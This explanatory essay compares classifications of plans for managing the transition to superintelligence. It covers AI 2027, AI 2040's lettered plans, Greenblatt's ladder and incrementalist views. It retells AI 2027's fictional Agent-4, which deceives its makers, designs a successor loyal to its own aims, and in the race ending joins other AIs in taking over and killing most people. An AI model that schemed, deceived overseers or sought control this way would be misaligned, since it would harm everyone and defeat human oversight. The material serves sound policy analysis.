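# Classifying plans for managing the transition to superintelligence, from muddling through to coordinated pacing

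## What counts as a plan for reaching superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The leading AI companies are trying to build it, and people who expect them to succeed disagree about what governments and companies should do in the meantime. Some would carry on much as now and deal with each problem as it appears, an approach called muddling through. Others want their own country to win the race to build it, or to hold its rivals back. Others want a slowdown, either by one company or country acting alone or by rival states that agree on a pace and check each other's compliance (coordinated pacing). A few want a halt with no fixed date for resuming. Several writers have sorted these proposals into types, but their schemes are hard to follow without some shared vocabulary and a clear idea of how a plan differs from a prediction.

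### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might reach superintelligence with a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. The AI Futures Project produced the story, and its first author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher.

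OpenBrain gets ahead through automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. By June 2027 in the story, it runs 250,000 copies of a model that write and test code at superhuman speed, while the human researchers give high-level feedback and try to keep up with the results. OpenBrain also depends on compute, which means the specialised chips needed to train and run AI and the computing work done on them. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. By the story's figures, GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, and OpenBrain's first important model takes 4×10²⁷, 200 times as many. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute, and mainly for that reason it moves at half the speed, even after China steals one of OpenBrain's models.

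A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a two-month lead over DeepCent in September 2027.

Takeoff is the period from AI that automates AI programming to AI powerful enough to take over or to count as superintelligence. In AI 2027, it lasts nine months, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. AI 2027 says the year's progress might plausibly go five times faster or slower, which would mean it took ten weeks or five years. Other writers measure takeoff between different points. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis that measures from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can readily automate 100%. A "one-year takeoff" in one source may therefore be much longer or shorter by another source's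 definition.

The last term is misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control from humans. OpenBrain's Agent-4 is an example. Its training rewards success at hard tasks far more reliably than it rewards honesty, and it comes to treat the company's rules as an annoyance. It then tries to design a successor that will serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's.

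Automated research makes the pace of development a strategic matter because it can turn a small gap in time into a large gap in ability. AI 2027 measures this effect with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, a company makes in one month the algorithmic progress that humans alone would make in ten. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June 2027 and 25 by August, so DeepCent's two-month lag is worth 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. A leader that pauses for two months loses that advantage, and a rival that sees the gap widening has reason to steal, bargain or attack before it is too late. Human supervisors also fall behind, since they need several days to check a day of the AI's work. Two things limit the speedup. About half of all progress comes from adding compute, which does not accelerate in the same way, so making algorithmic progress ten times faster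 makes overall progress only about five times faster. Ideas also run out. If human scientists would reach hard limits after five to ten years, AI research with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days and then stall. How much the pace matters depends on how strong this feedback is, and much of the disagreement between plans comes from that question.

### Forecast, scenario, plan and doctrine

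A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, whether or not it is likely. A plan sets out who should do what, and when. A doctrine is a belief about what advanced AI leads to, such as human extinction, national dominance or no dramatic change. Real documents usually contain more than one of these, which leads people to judge one by the standards of another, such as criticizing a plan for being a bad prediction.

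*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a scenario, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. By October 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers have circumstantial evidence that their model Agent-4 is working against them, and someone has leaked the evidence to the press. The scenario's two endings diverge at the meeting where a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model.

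In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to its own specification, and Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the company, then to the government and the military. The 2029 deal between America and China to end their arms build-up and use AI peacefully is really a bargain between two misaligned AI systems. In 2030, when people have become an obstacle to its factories, the systems' joint successor uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone.

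In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut the links between copies of Agent-4, question them separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. Its replacement reasons in English that humans can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. The President restores the lead by forcing the trailing American companies to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and a deal with China follows in July. Humans remain in charge, but in practice only a small committee of them holds power.

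The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is best read as a conditional forecast. If things go well from the bad position where that ending begins, they probably go roughly this way, and with a good deal of luck. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors said they preferred the choice to slow down, but declined to endorse much of what follows it. They added in a footnote that they were not mixing prediction with recommendation and hoped that none of it would happen. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team wanted to show what success might look like. They tried for some time to write a version that did not depend on solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend) in two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable.

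Because AI 2027 is a scenario, it also differs somewhat from what its authors believed. It is set in 2027 because they thought that was the single most likely year for AI that matches humans across the board, but their median dates ran from 2028 to 2035. Every added detail makes a story less probable, and Lifland put the chance of the particular goals that the AI has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. Leaving out all strange events would also make the story less realistic. In Lifland's example from AXRP, each month carries a 3% chance of some very strange event. A writer who picks the most likely option every month will never include one, but the chance of at least one over two years is about 52% if the months are independent. The improbability of a 6–4 vote is therefore not a strong objection to the forecast. Objections matter more when they concern what the authors tried to get right: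 the dates, the speed of takeoff, the misalignment and the government's growing involvement.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a plan told as a scenario. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. AI Futures Project's launch post gives 2030 as the date for superintelligence without the agreement. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the deal as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions. Co-author Thomas Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". *AI 2040* calls this course Plan A and contrasts it with four lettered alternatives.

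The authors recommend that governments adopt the plan and do not expect them to, but they still predict what would follow if it were adopted well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves their interests. A critic can therefore object that the plan's intended outcome is undesirable, or that China or the companies would react differently. The objection that Washington will never adopt the plan is weaker against a recommendation than against a prediction, but it has some force because the authors also call the plan plausible enough to aim for.

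Plan A rests on AI Futures Project's view that humans will not keep effective control if the race continues, and that even a technical success would leave a tiny group in command of the world's only superintelligences. Many objections to Plan A are really objections to this view. Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest critics think superintelligence is not coming soon, in which case a slowdown would be unnecessary.

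People who share a doctrine can still have different plans. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people in both the US and China come to believe that whichever country leads in AI could soon overpower the other. OpenBrain's executives conclude that America should press on because it is winning. China's leader, who has also heard an alarming case that the AIs are misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. Much of the difference between their plans comes from which country is ahead.

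### Sorting worlds is not sorting plans

Governments and think tanks have been producing sets of AI scenarios for some years, but these classify possible futures rather than plans. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five possible versions of 2030, based on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation. The method comes from a first edition, begun in 2023, which used five uncertainties and assigned two extreme outcomes to each, producing 32 combinations. Officials removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses a similar method. Its two main variables are whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many develop the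 most advanced AI. Each of its five stories begins in mid-2025 and has two endings.

| Set | Scenario | The world it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Slow Burn | Progress slows, adoption stays limited, security measures contain most harms |
| | Open Frontier | Progress slows but use spreads widely, and security measures struggle |
| | Augmented Growth | Progress continues, humans stay involved in most tasks, the economy booms |
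| | Transformation Economy | Progress continues, AI displaces many workers, profits go mostly overseas |
| | Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; misaligned systems pose severe risks |
| CFG | Plateau | AI hits technical limits; ends in a "bright winter" or in widespread cybercrime |
| | Big AI | A few firms dominate; ends in a lively agent economy or in corporate blackmail of Europe |
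| | Diplomacy | A rogue AI incident brings states together; ends in a licensing treaty or an unstable pause |
| | Arms race | America and China run secret state projects; ends in war or a wary balance |
| | Take-off | AI automates its own research; ends in abundance under AI stewardship or in loss of control |

The British set deliberately leaves out plans. It assumes no policy response from the UK government and gives no likelihoods, so that a department can test its own policies in each of the five worlds. The worlds do include decisions made by others, since global cooperation is one of the six uncertainties. A pact between Washington and Beijing is a policy option for a US official, but a UK official has to treat it as an outside condition. Any classification of plans therefore has to specify whose plans they are. *AI 2040* classifies the main ways in which the United States could respond.

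"Diplomacy" and "Arms race" in the CFG set sound more like strategies, but the same proposal appears in both. In the arms-race scenario, China calls for a joint pause on military AI in July 2028, and America refuses because it has no way to verify one. In the diplomacy scenario, a leading company asks both governments to ban models above a certain capability. The two leaders agree only to limit public release, leaving research inside the companies unrestricted. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems and a licensing treaty follows, while in the other they don't, and both countries drift back into competition through "pilot" projects. A reader who classified plans by scenario would count one plan twice and credit diplomacy with an outcome that a laboratory breakthrough produced.

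*AI 2027* includes a small classification of plans. In the slowdown ending, American officials ask their best model for a way forward in February 2028 and get three strategies: hold back and let China pull ahead, race hard enough to defeat China, or make a deal. The President chooses to race, but five months later he has a deal.

### What a classification is for

Much of the public argument about AI concerns single measures, which are seldom plans. Astral Codex Ten suggests using Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres, looser safety rules to compete with China, or a job retraining programme, this means asking where the proposal ultimately leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. Classifying the measure helps answer where it leads. A data-centre ban might be one country slowing down alone, the first step toward a treaty, or the start of a permanent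 halt, and each calls for different next steps.

Sorting also reveals a plan's assumptions. The slowdown ending works because OpenBrain can lose a couple of months and still lead. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an alternative story that reflects how close the leading companies seemed at the start of that year, two strong American competitors trail OpenBrain by only one month. A company in that position would fall behind if it stopped for two or three months, so having the leader slow down for safety is a plan only if its lead is long enough. Political assumptions can be harder to see. A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's launch post argued that Plan A needs American leaders to accept by 2028 that AI and China are one problem, which most politicians do not, and that it overlooks the possibility of Washington taking over the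 AI companies.

Since nobody knows which plan governments will follow, if any, it is also useful to find work that would help under several of them. Protecting models from theft is a fair candidate. It preserves a lead both for those who want to win and for those who want to use the lead to work on safety, and an agreement to go slowly achieves little if a third party can steal the most capable system. Chips with tamper-resistant monitoring are another candidate. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States first requires them, with location tracking, while tightening export controls against China. Eight months later, the two countries are refitting their data centres with tamper-evident chips to enforce a treaty.

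## The classifications in use and how their categories line up

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI under the letters A to E. Nine months later *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt wrote with five others, kept the letters but changed what several of them mean. Other writers prefer names such as "dominance" or "strategic advantage", and some use only two camps. The schemes cover mostly the same plans but sort them by different criteria, so matching their categories by label leads to some bad mistakes.

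### Greenblatt's ladder of political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, classifies plans by how much effort governments and companies are willing to make, because that determines how much time there is for safety work. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for American developers, who use it for safety work. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work and aims for a quick and possibly rickety handoff, in which people give AI systems so much authority that people could no longer take it back.

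In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute and very little support from anyone in charge. In Plan E, almost nobody is making a dedicated effort, so the main job is to create some political will.

These plans also describe circumstances. A safety researcher at an AI company can't choose Plan A, since that takes several governments. Greenblatt asks what such a person should do, given how much everyone else cares. This explains how Greenblatt could conclude in 2025 that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where company staff and managers matter most, and then co-write a recommendation of Plan A in 2026. The 2025 conclusion depends on how likely each level of will is and how much risk remains at each. Greenblatt's estimates of the chance of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

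Political will and available time both decrease from Plan A to Plan C. Plans D and E differ instead in how many people and chips go to safety, and neither has a set number of months.

### What Washington does in 2029

*AI 2040* sorts by how the United States responds in 2029, when the scenario reaches its fork. The definitions are in a supplement by Eli Lifland called "Comparing Possible Plans". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers from the Japanese software and consulting firm TIMEWELL, summarises them roughly as follows:

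- Plan A: the US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and almost all AI research becomes public.
- Plan B: the US sabotages China's AI programme to widen the American lead, and spends the lead on safety. One variant uses physical attacks and the other only cyberattacks and interference with supply chains.
- Plan C+: the US sabotages nobody, but slows its own companies by at least two months through regulation, with help from measures such as export controls.
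- Plan C: the leading company slows down by at least a month on its own initiative, with no national regulation.
- Plan D: companies race through the automation of AI research at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of their resources going to safety.
- Plan E: the same race with less than 1% for safety.
- Plan S: the most advanced AI stops improving for at least a few years.

Different kinds of criteria separate the categories in this list: a share of resources between D and E, a month of delay between C and D, a law between C and C+, and a hostile act between C+ and B. Some cases therefore fall between the definitions. Suppose Congress passed a law that slowed the leading companies by six weeks. The delay would be too short for C+, and the law would rule out C. Most readers would probably call it a weak C+, but they would be judging by the spirit of the scheme.

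Most of the plans also have two names, which can confuse readers of press coverage. Plan C is "Burn the Lead" on the website and "The Slowdown" in the PDF, even though Plan A is called "Verified Slowdown" on the website. Plan B is "Fight China" in one version and "Sabotage" in the other. The meaning of "Plan A" has also changed. In Greenblatt's post it is the case with the most political will, while AI Futures Project chose the name for its scenario to signal a recommendation.

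Because the question is about the US government, every other country appears in the scheme as a partner, a target or a competitor. The list has no Plan B for China, though China could sabotage American projects as readily as the United States could sabotage Chinese ones. In Hamamoto's account of the Plan C chapter, a coalition of middle powers pushes hard for a deal to prevent an intelligence explosion, but the outcome still counts as Plan C because the Americans and Chinese can't agree on inspections.

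### Schemes that cut in other places

In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh sorts plans by the arrangement that is supposed to keep the world safe, then asks what would have to be true for each to work. Under "dominance", the United States or an American company gets well ahead in AI, uses the lead for safety research, and manages everyone else with sanctions, threats and a share of the benefits. "Relinquishment" is a moratorium on AI above a certain capability, with agreed criteria for ending it. "Immunization" leaves development alone and builds up society's defences, such as hardened infrastructure and early warning of pandemics. In "standardization", several countries develop AI in parallel under common rules, and an international body inspects their data centres much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In "coproduction", countries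 pool their resources in one project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Two of Parikh's plans, immunization and coproduction, have no lettered counterpart in *AI 2040*. Immunization doesn't set a pace, so a government could pursue it alongside a race, a slowdown or a treaty. Parikh says it needs a gradual takeoff so that defences can keep up, but nothing in the plan makes takeoff gradual. Coproduction is about who owns the most advanced AI. A joint project among all the major powers could go as slowly as its members liked, and if it went slowly, it would resemble Plan A. A joint project among American allies would be more like Plan B, which in the *AI 2040* appendix begins with a US-led coalition that offers AI to its members and treats non-members as adversaries.

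Parikh says that the five categories can be combined, for example as coproduction within a dominant coalition. A reader who commented on the essay liked the split but said that their own version gives more weight to the role of companies relative to governments. That point is fair, because Parikh's dominance category covers both a government project and a private American company, and those would differ greatly in who could order a slowdown.

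Martin, Bullock and Katzke's *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* sorts strategies into only three categories, based on the relationship between the leading states: cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium. It then compares how each would fare depending on how difficult alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. "Strategic advantage" covers both sprinting to superintelligence and getting ahead in order to slow down, which *AI 2040* treats as very different plans.

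*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four scenarios for how governments might respond. In "Off Switch and Halt", which Barnett and Scher favour, countries first build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI and later use them to halt its development. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", companies are in charge and face little regulation, much as they do today. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow one another down through sabotage and deterrence. The four scenarios differ in what governments do, so they are closer to plan types than the British and European scenarios are.

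The simplest schemes have two categories. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and rewrote parts of *AI 2040*, merges its lettered plans into two groups in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). His "Plan A" combines A, S and "Other", and means working for a global pause, ideally for decades. His "Plan C" combines B, C+, C and "sort of D", and applies if no such pause happens. Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over the others allows, then release what they hope is an aligned superintelligence just before the others catch up.

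Alexander sorts plans by which preparations would be useful now. Public awareness, better-informed politicians and verification technology help with a global pause. If the race can't be stopped, it matters more that the leading companies care about alignment, have good alignment teams and will actually use their lead time for alignment work. Alexander wants people to work as hard as they can for the pause while keeping the fallback ready.

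The physicist Max Tegmark instead splits people into "Camp A", which wants to race to superintelligence safely, and "Camp B", which doesn't want to race to it at all. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, rejects this framing as counterproductive. One problem with the framing is that someone like Alexander seems to belong in both camps, because a person can prefer not to race and still think it worth preparing for the case where others do.

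*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori and colleagues, sorts beliefs about what advanced AI will do. The dominance doctrine is the prediction that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine is the prediction that humans will lose control of superintelligence and die or be permanently disempowered. The replacement doctrine is the prediction that AI will take over many human tasks without transforming or ending civilisation. None of these is a plan, and only the replacement doctrine comes close to implying one, since anyone who holds it has little reason to support a slowdown. Someone who holds the extinction doctrine might want a halt, or might join a leading company in the hope that it will use its lead to make AI safer.

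### The categories side by side

The table is organized by *AI 2040*'s letters because that scheme has the most detailed definitions. Matches with other schemes are approximate. Any takeoff length in the table is Lifland's median, as reported by Hamamoto, for the time from an automated coder to AI capable of takeover, assuming that the US attempts the plan from early 2029.

| Plan type | Closest categories elsewhere | Who slows down | What happens to rivals | Resulting delay | What others can check |
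|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (*AI 2040* D and E) | Greenblatt's D and E; Light-Touch; US National Project | Nobody | The leader tries to outrun them | None by design; D's takeoff lasts about 1 year | Company reports, plus briefings for officials and auditors |
| Burning the lead (C) | Greenblatt's C; part of Alexander's C | The leading company | They keep going and catch up | At least a month; takeoff about 1.1 years | Nothing across borders |
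| National regulation (C+) | Greenblatt's B, if the lead is long enough | Companies in one country | Export controls and similar measures | At least two months; takeoff about 1.5 years | A national regulator checks its own companies |
| Sabotage (B) | Greenblatt's B, if the lead is long enough; some forms of Parikh's dominance | The attacking country, once it is far enough ahead | Cyberattacks, supply-chain interference or physical attacks | Takeoff about 2 years (cyber) or 3 years (physical) | Outsiders can't check the attacker |
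| Verified slowdown (A) | Greenblatt's A; standardization; cooperative development | All parties to the deal | They join it | Takeoff about 6 years | Chips, training runs and most research |
| Halt (S) | Global moratorium; Off Switch and Halt; relinquishment, loosely | Everyone | They join it | At least a few years, with no set end | Chips, large training runs and a ban on research into better algorithms |

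The mismatch over Plan B matters most in practice. Greenblatt defines Plan B by its result, a lead of one to three years secured by the US government, while *AI 2040* defines it by its method, sabotage. The government in Greenblatt's Plan B could use sabotage, but it could also rely on export controls and better security against theft, which would make the plan C+ in *AI 2040*. A sabotage campaign that gained only five months would be Plan B in *AI 2040* but would fall short of Greenblatt's. An official who heard that experts favoured "Plan B over Plan C" could think they had endorsed attacks on Chinese data centres, when they had only said that more time is better than less.

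Both schemes have a similar Plan C, but the amounts of time differ. Greenblatt's leading company has a lead of two to nine months. Lifland's median takeoff is only about a tenth of a year, or roughly five weeks, longer under Plan C than under Plan D. Part of the gap arises because a lead is the time available, and the company uses only some of it. The industry has also become more crowded. In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the distance between leading companies was closer to zero to two months than the three to nine it had expected. On that evidence, Greenblatt's Plan C may describe a situation that no company was in by early 2026.

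Both versions of Plan A have a ten-year figure, but the match is partly a coincidence because the figures measure different things. Greenblatt's is the time available for safety work. In *AI 2040*, the figure is how much later superintelligence arrives than it would without the deal. Lifland's median takeoff under Plan A is shorter, at about six years, because the measurement stops at AI that could take over, which comes before superintelligence, and because the estimate covers worse versions of the plan than the one in the scenario.

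Some categories sound alike but mean different things. Tegmark's Camp A, the people who want to race safely, is close to the opposite of Plan A in either scheme. The dominance doctrine is a prediction, while Parikh's dominance is a strategy for America. In Barnett and Scher's "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back, whereas in *AI 2040*'s Plan B one side attacks to pull ahead and the other side's retaliation is an unwanted consequence.

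Parikh's relinquishment is harder to place. It resembles Plan S because it stops the development of AI above a threshold, but the stop lasts only several years, and the plan sets criteria for resuming and ends with a phased restart under a cooperative framework. *AI 2040*'s Plan A also includes two pauses. New training runs stop in 2029 while inspectors set up verification, and capabilities stop rising in 2035, when AI matches top human experts. A pause of a few years is therefore not enough to make a plan a halt. It is more useful to classify plans by whether the agreement includes a route back to development. This puts relinquishment nearer to A, although most people who heard the word "moratorium" would classify it as S.

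### Whether the plans form one scale

Buck Shlegeris, in a comment that Zvi reproduces, called *AI 2040* the best summary of "the spectrum of possible plans" for preventing an AI catastrophe. The plans do form a spectrum in takeoff length. From shortest to longest, they are D, C, C+, B by cyberattack, B by physical attack, A, and S. Plan S has no figure but is meant to be the slowest. Compared with Plan D's one year, takeoff is longer by roughly five weeks under C, six months under C+, one to two years under B, and five years under A. These are differences between medians, and Lifland is very unsure of the precise estimates, but the order is plausible.

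The first problem with treating the plans as a scale is Plan B's place in the middle. On a true scale, a government going from a short slowdown to a long one would pass through the points between, but a government moving from national regulation (C+) to a treaty (A) would not go through sabotage (B). Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 AI Futures Project suggested it might be best to start with regulation at home and then try to extend it internationally, which would mean going straight from C+ to A. Sabotage would make a treaty harder to reach. In the Plan B chapter of *AI 2040*, other countries ask how they could verify that America is keeping to its own rules, and they get no satisfying answer because Washington won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

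A scale of speed gives the same score to any two cases with the same delay, even if they leave developers in different positions. For example, American cyberattacks might hold China back and give American developers two extra years, or the US and China might sign a deal that collapses after two years. In the sabotage case, a single project under the president's control has the best AI and must keep sabotaging China to preserve the extra time. In the treaty case, if the deal resembles Plan A, both countries have published their methods, several companies are close to the frontier, and inspectors know where nearly all the chips are. The treaty case could still end badly, because both sides might restart the race immediately with neither far ahead, whereas the sabotage case at least leaves one developer with a lead it can use.

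Plan A also involves the threat of sabotage. Its final guarantee is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country builds new data centres where the other could seize or threaten them, so a country that breaks the deal expects to lose its own chips. Under standardization, Parikh likewise includes both inspections and part of the idea of deterring rival AI projects by threatening sabotage. Plans A and B differ in what triggers an attack. Plan B targets a rival because it is making progress, so the rival can avoid attack only by giving up the race. Under Plan A, the destruction comes if the agreement breaks down, and a country can avoid it by keeping its word.

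Length of takeoff is also a poor guide to how much safety work gets done. By Lifland's medians, takeoff lasts six times as long under Plan A as under Plan D. But by the supplement's estimates, safety researchers put in a million person-years under Plan A and 200 under Plan D, a ratio of 5,000 to 1. The estimates for computing power devoted to safety are 100 billion Nvidia H100 chip-years under Plan A and 500,000 under Plan D, a ratio of 200,000 to 1. Most of the gap must therefore come from how many people and chips are devoted to safety at any one time. A verified slowdown in which companies spent the extra years building products would score well on speed but might achieve little.

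Among the slowest plans, going slower may not provide more time in total. *AI 2040* predicts that even a well-run halt could collapse within about a decade and lead to another race, with less alignment research done than under Plan A because researchers would have had only weaker AI to study. It also says that Plan S might be better than Plan A, leaving open which of its two slowest plans is safer. Ordering plans by speed may therefore not order them by safety, though people who do so usually assume that slower plans are both safer and more demanding.

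Greenblatt's scale of political will has a similar weakness around Plan B, because different plans need different kinds of will. A treaty needs several governments to want roughly the same thing at the same time, though each might have to give up fairly little at first. Physical sabotage needs only one government, but that government has to merge its companies' work into a single project and accept a serious risk of war. Either could take more political will, depending on the country and the year. Greenblatt's order holds if "will" means concern about misalignment that governments share, but it is much less obvious if "will" means what a government is prepared to risk.

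The answers to four questions describe the plans better than a single scale does: who has to slow down, what happens to rivals, how long the delay can last, and what outsiders can verify. The table uses these questions but omits at least one other that matters, which is how widely control of the best AI is spread. Of the lettered plans, Plan A spreads control most widely and Plan B concentrates it most, so they are at opposite ends of that measure even though they are next to each other when the plans are ordered by speed.

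Alexander and Tegmark each split the plans in two for different purposes, but they draw the line in about the same place, with A and S on one side and B, C and D on the other. The three strategies of Martin, Bullock and Katzke are also divided there. Most classifiers seem to separate plans by whether rivals have agreed to slow down, whatever else they sort by. The divisions among competitive plans vary more between classifications, and Alexander merges them.

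Plans can also change category over time. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* starts as Plan C, becomes a race again and ends with a treaty. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reaction Zvi also reproduces, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Parikh suggests relinquishment as a temporary bridge to standardization. A label describes only one stage of such a plan, so it helps to include the date.

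Many published proposals are too general to place with any confidence. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) links to several, including the White House's AI Action Plan and an OpenAI paper on industrial policy, and points out that nobody has publicly worked any of them through as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A. Larsen sees this as a reason to write more scenarios. Without that detail, a classifier can't tell whether a document that calls for American leadership and responsible development describes Plan B, C+, C or D. The answer depends on what its authors would do if a dangerous model appeared while a Chinese company was two months behind.

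Plan D raises this problem for governments that have no document. AI Futures Project introduces its alternatives as the main ways the US could respond "(or not)", and Hamamoto reads Plan D as the "or not", what happens by default if nobody decides anything. Yet the Plan D chapter describes a policy of beating China to superintelligence, which is a decision. Barnett and Scher put drift under Light-Touch and a deliberate government race under US National Project. The speed may be the same in both, but a single bad incident might be enough to change a drifting government's course, whereas a government that has chosen to race would have to abandon that goal before it could slow down.

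## Muddling through

Muddling through means dealing with problems one at a time as they appear, without choosing an overall pace for AI development. People mostly use the phrase as a criticism, but it also names a serious theory of how governments should make policy. Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, defended small, revisable steps against comprehensive planning, and some opponents of an AI slowdown now argue similarly. Others use the label for a race among companies that nobody decided to hold. Deliberately taking small steps is different from drifting into a race, although the two can look alike for years.

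### Lindblom's argument

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, imagined an official who has to set policy on inflation. The official could rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy by how well it served them. Lindblom called this the root method, because it starts from the fundamentals each time. He thought nobody could do it for a complicated problem. Officials lack the information and the time, and people often don't know how much of one value they would give up for another until they face a choice.

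Lindblom thought that in practice officials used the branch method, in which they compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, pick one, see what happens and expect to repeat the process. The economist John Kay describes this as building out step by step from the current situation. Kay rediscovered Lindblom's article in an old collection of business strategy classics and found it was the only one in the book still widely cited.

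Lindblom's main claim was that small steps avoid lasting mistakes. Earlier steps provide evidence about what similar steps will do, and no step requires predicting a world very unlike the present one. Each step also tests the prediction behind the last, and officials can usually correct an error quickly. He also argued that most important interests have an agency or a lobby to look after them, so when one official overlooks a consequence, someone else will probably complain. He admitted that people who consider only small departures from current policy may miss an excellent option that would require a larger change.

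The argument works when errors are visible, small and reversible. Inflation policy roughly meets those conditions. A central bank that sets interest rates slightly too high does limited damage, sees the effect in the figures and can cut rates. The problem must also change slowly enough that the lessons of one step apply to the next.

Much of the harm AI does also fits this description. If a company's hiring software discriminates, or a chatbot gives bad medical advice, people can find the fault, fix it, and take account of it in the next regulation. Misaligned takeover fits poorly, because an AI system that hides its aims makes the error hard to see, and humans who have lost control can't try again. Automated AI research could also change the problem between one step and the next.

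### Incrementalism as a policy

The best-known recent case for treating AI this way is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and call it "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades while people and institutions remain in charge. Their central argument is that diffusion, the process by which people put an invention to use, is slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and companies and regulators have reason to be careful.

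Their policy is resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and recovering from any kind of harm, for example through stronger cyber defences and better incident reporting. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers, partly because a world that depends on a few systems has more to lose when one of them fails. This is a deliberate strategy, and it includes an argument that Lindblom's conditions hold, because if AI spreads slowly, its errors will appear while they are still small.

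The diffusion argument is strongest for hospitals, banks and government departments, and weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost as soon as they have trained it. They don't need to persuade a cautious customer, and their staff already know how to use the model. A believer in fast takeoff can therefore accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the wider economy and still expect very rapid progress inside a few companies. To rule that out, incrementalists must also argue that research itself will stay slow, perhaps because it requires experiments and data from the outside world.

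The journalist Timothy Lee has a different doubt, about how much power superintelligence would bring. In a reaction that Zvi reproduces, Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like Lee who don't. Lee could be right even if AI soon passes human experts at most tasks. A reader who works on AI deployment made the point more concretely under Zvi's post. This reader mostly deferred to others on timing, but thought that liability, procurement, tacit knowledge and organizational inertia would hold back even very capable systems.

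Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also favored a kind of incrementalism, but he started from the opposite premise, that misaligned AI is a serious danger. In 2023 he proposed a "playbook" instead of a plan. He thought a plan makes sense when doing nothing almost guarantees failure and several specific things must go right, as when starting a company. But he thought the world had a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even without much extra effort, so it made sense to collect measures that would each help a little if they went fairly well and a lot if they went very well. The four main measures were alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security.

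Standards are one example of how the playbook was supposed to work. At first, a few companies might agree not to release a model capable of copying itself and surviving on other computers unless auditors had approved its security and alignment. The rules would be vague and companies could evade them, but carelessness would become more embarrassing. Governments might later copy the rules into law. In the most ambitious version, the United States would impose them on other countries through sanctions or even cyberwarfare. A playbook that starts with voluntary standards could end in national pacing or in something close to *AI 2040*'s Plan B.

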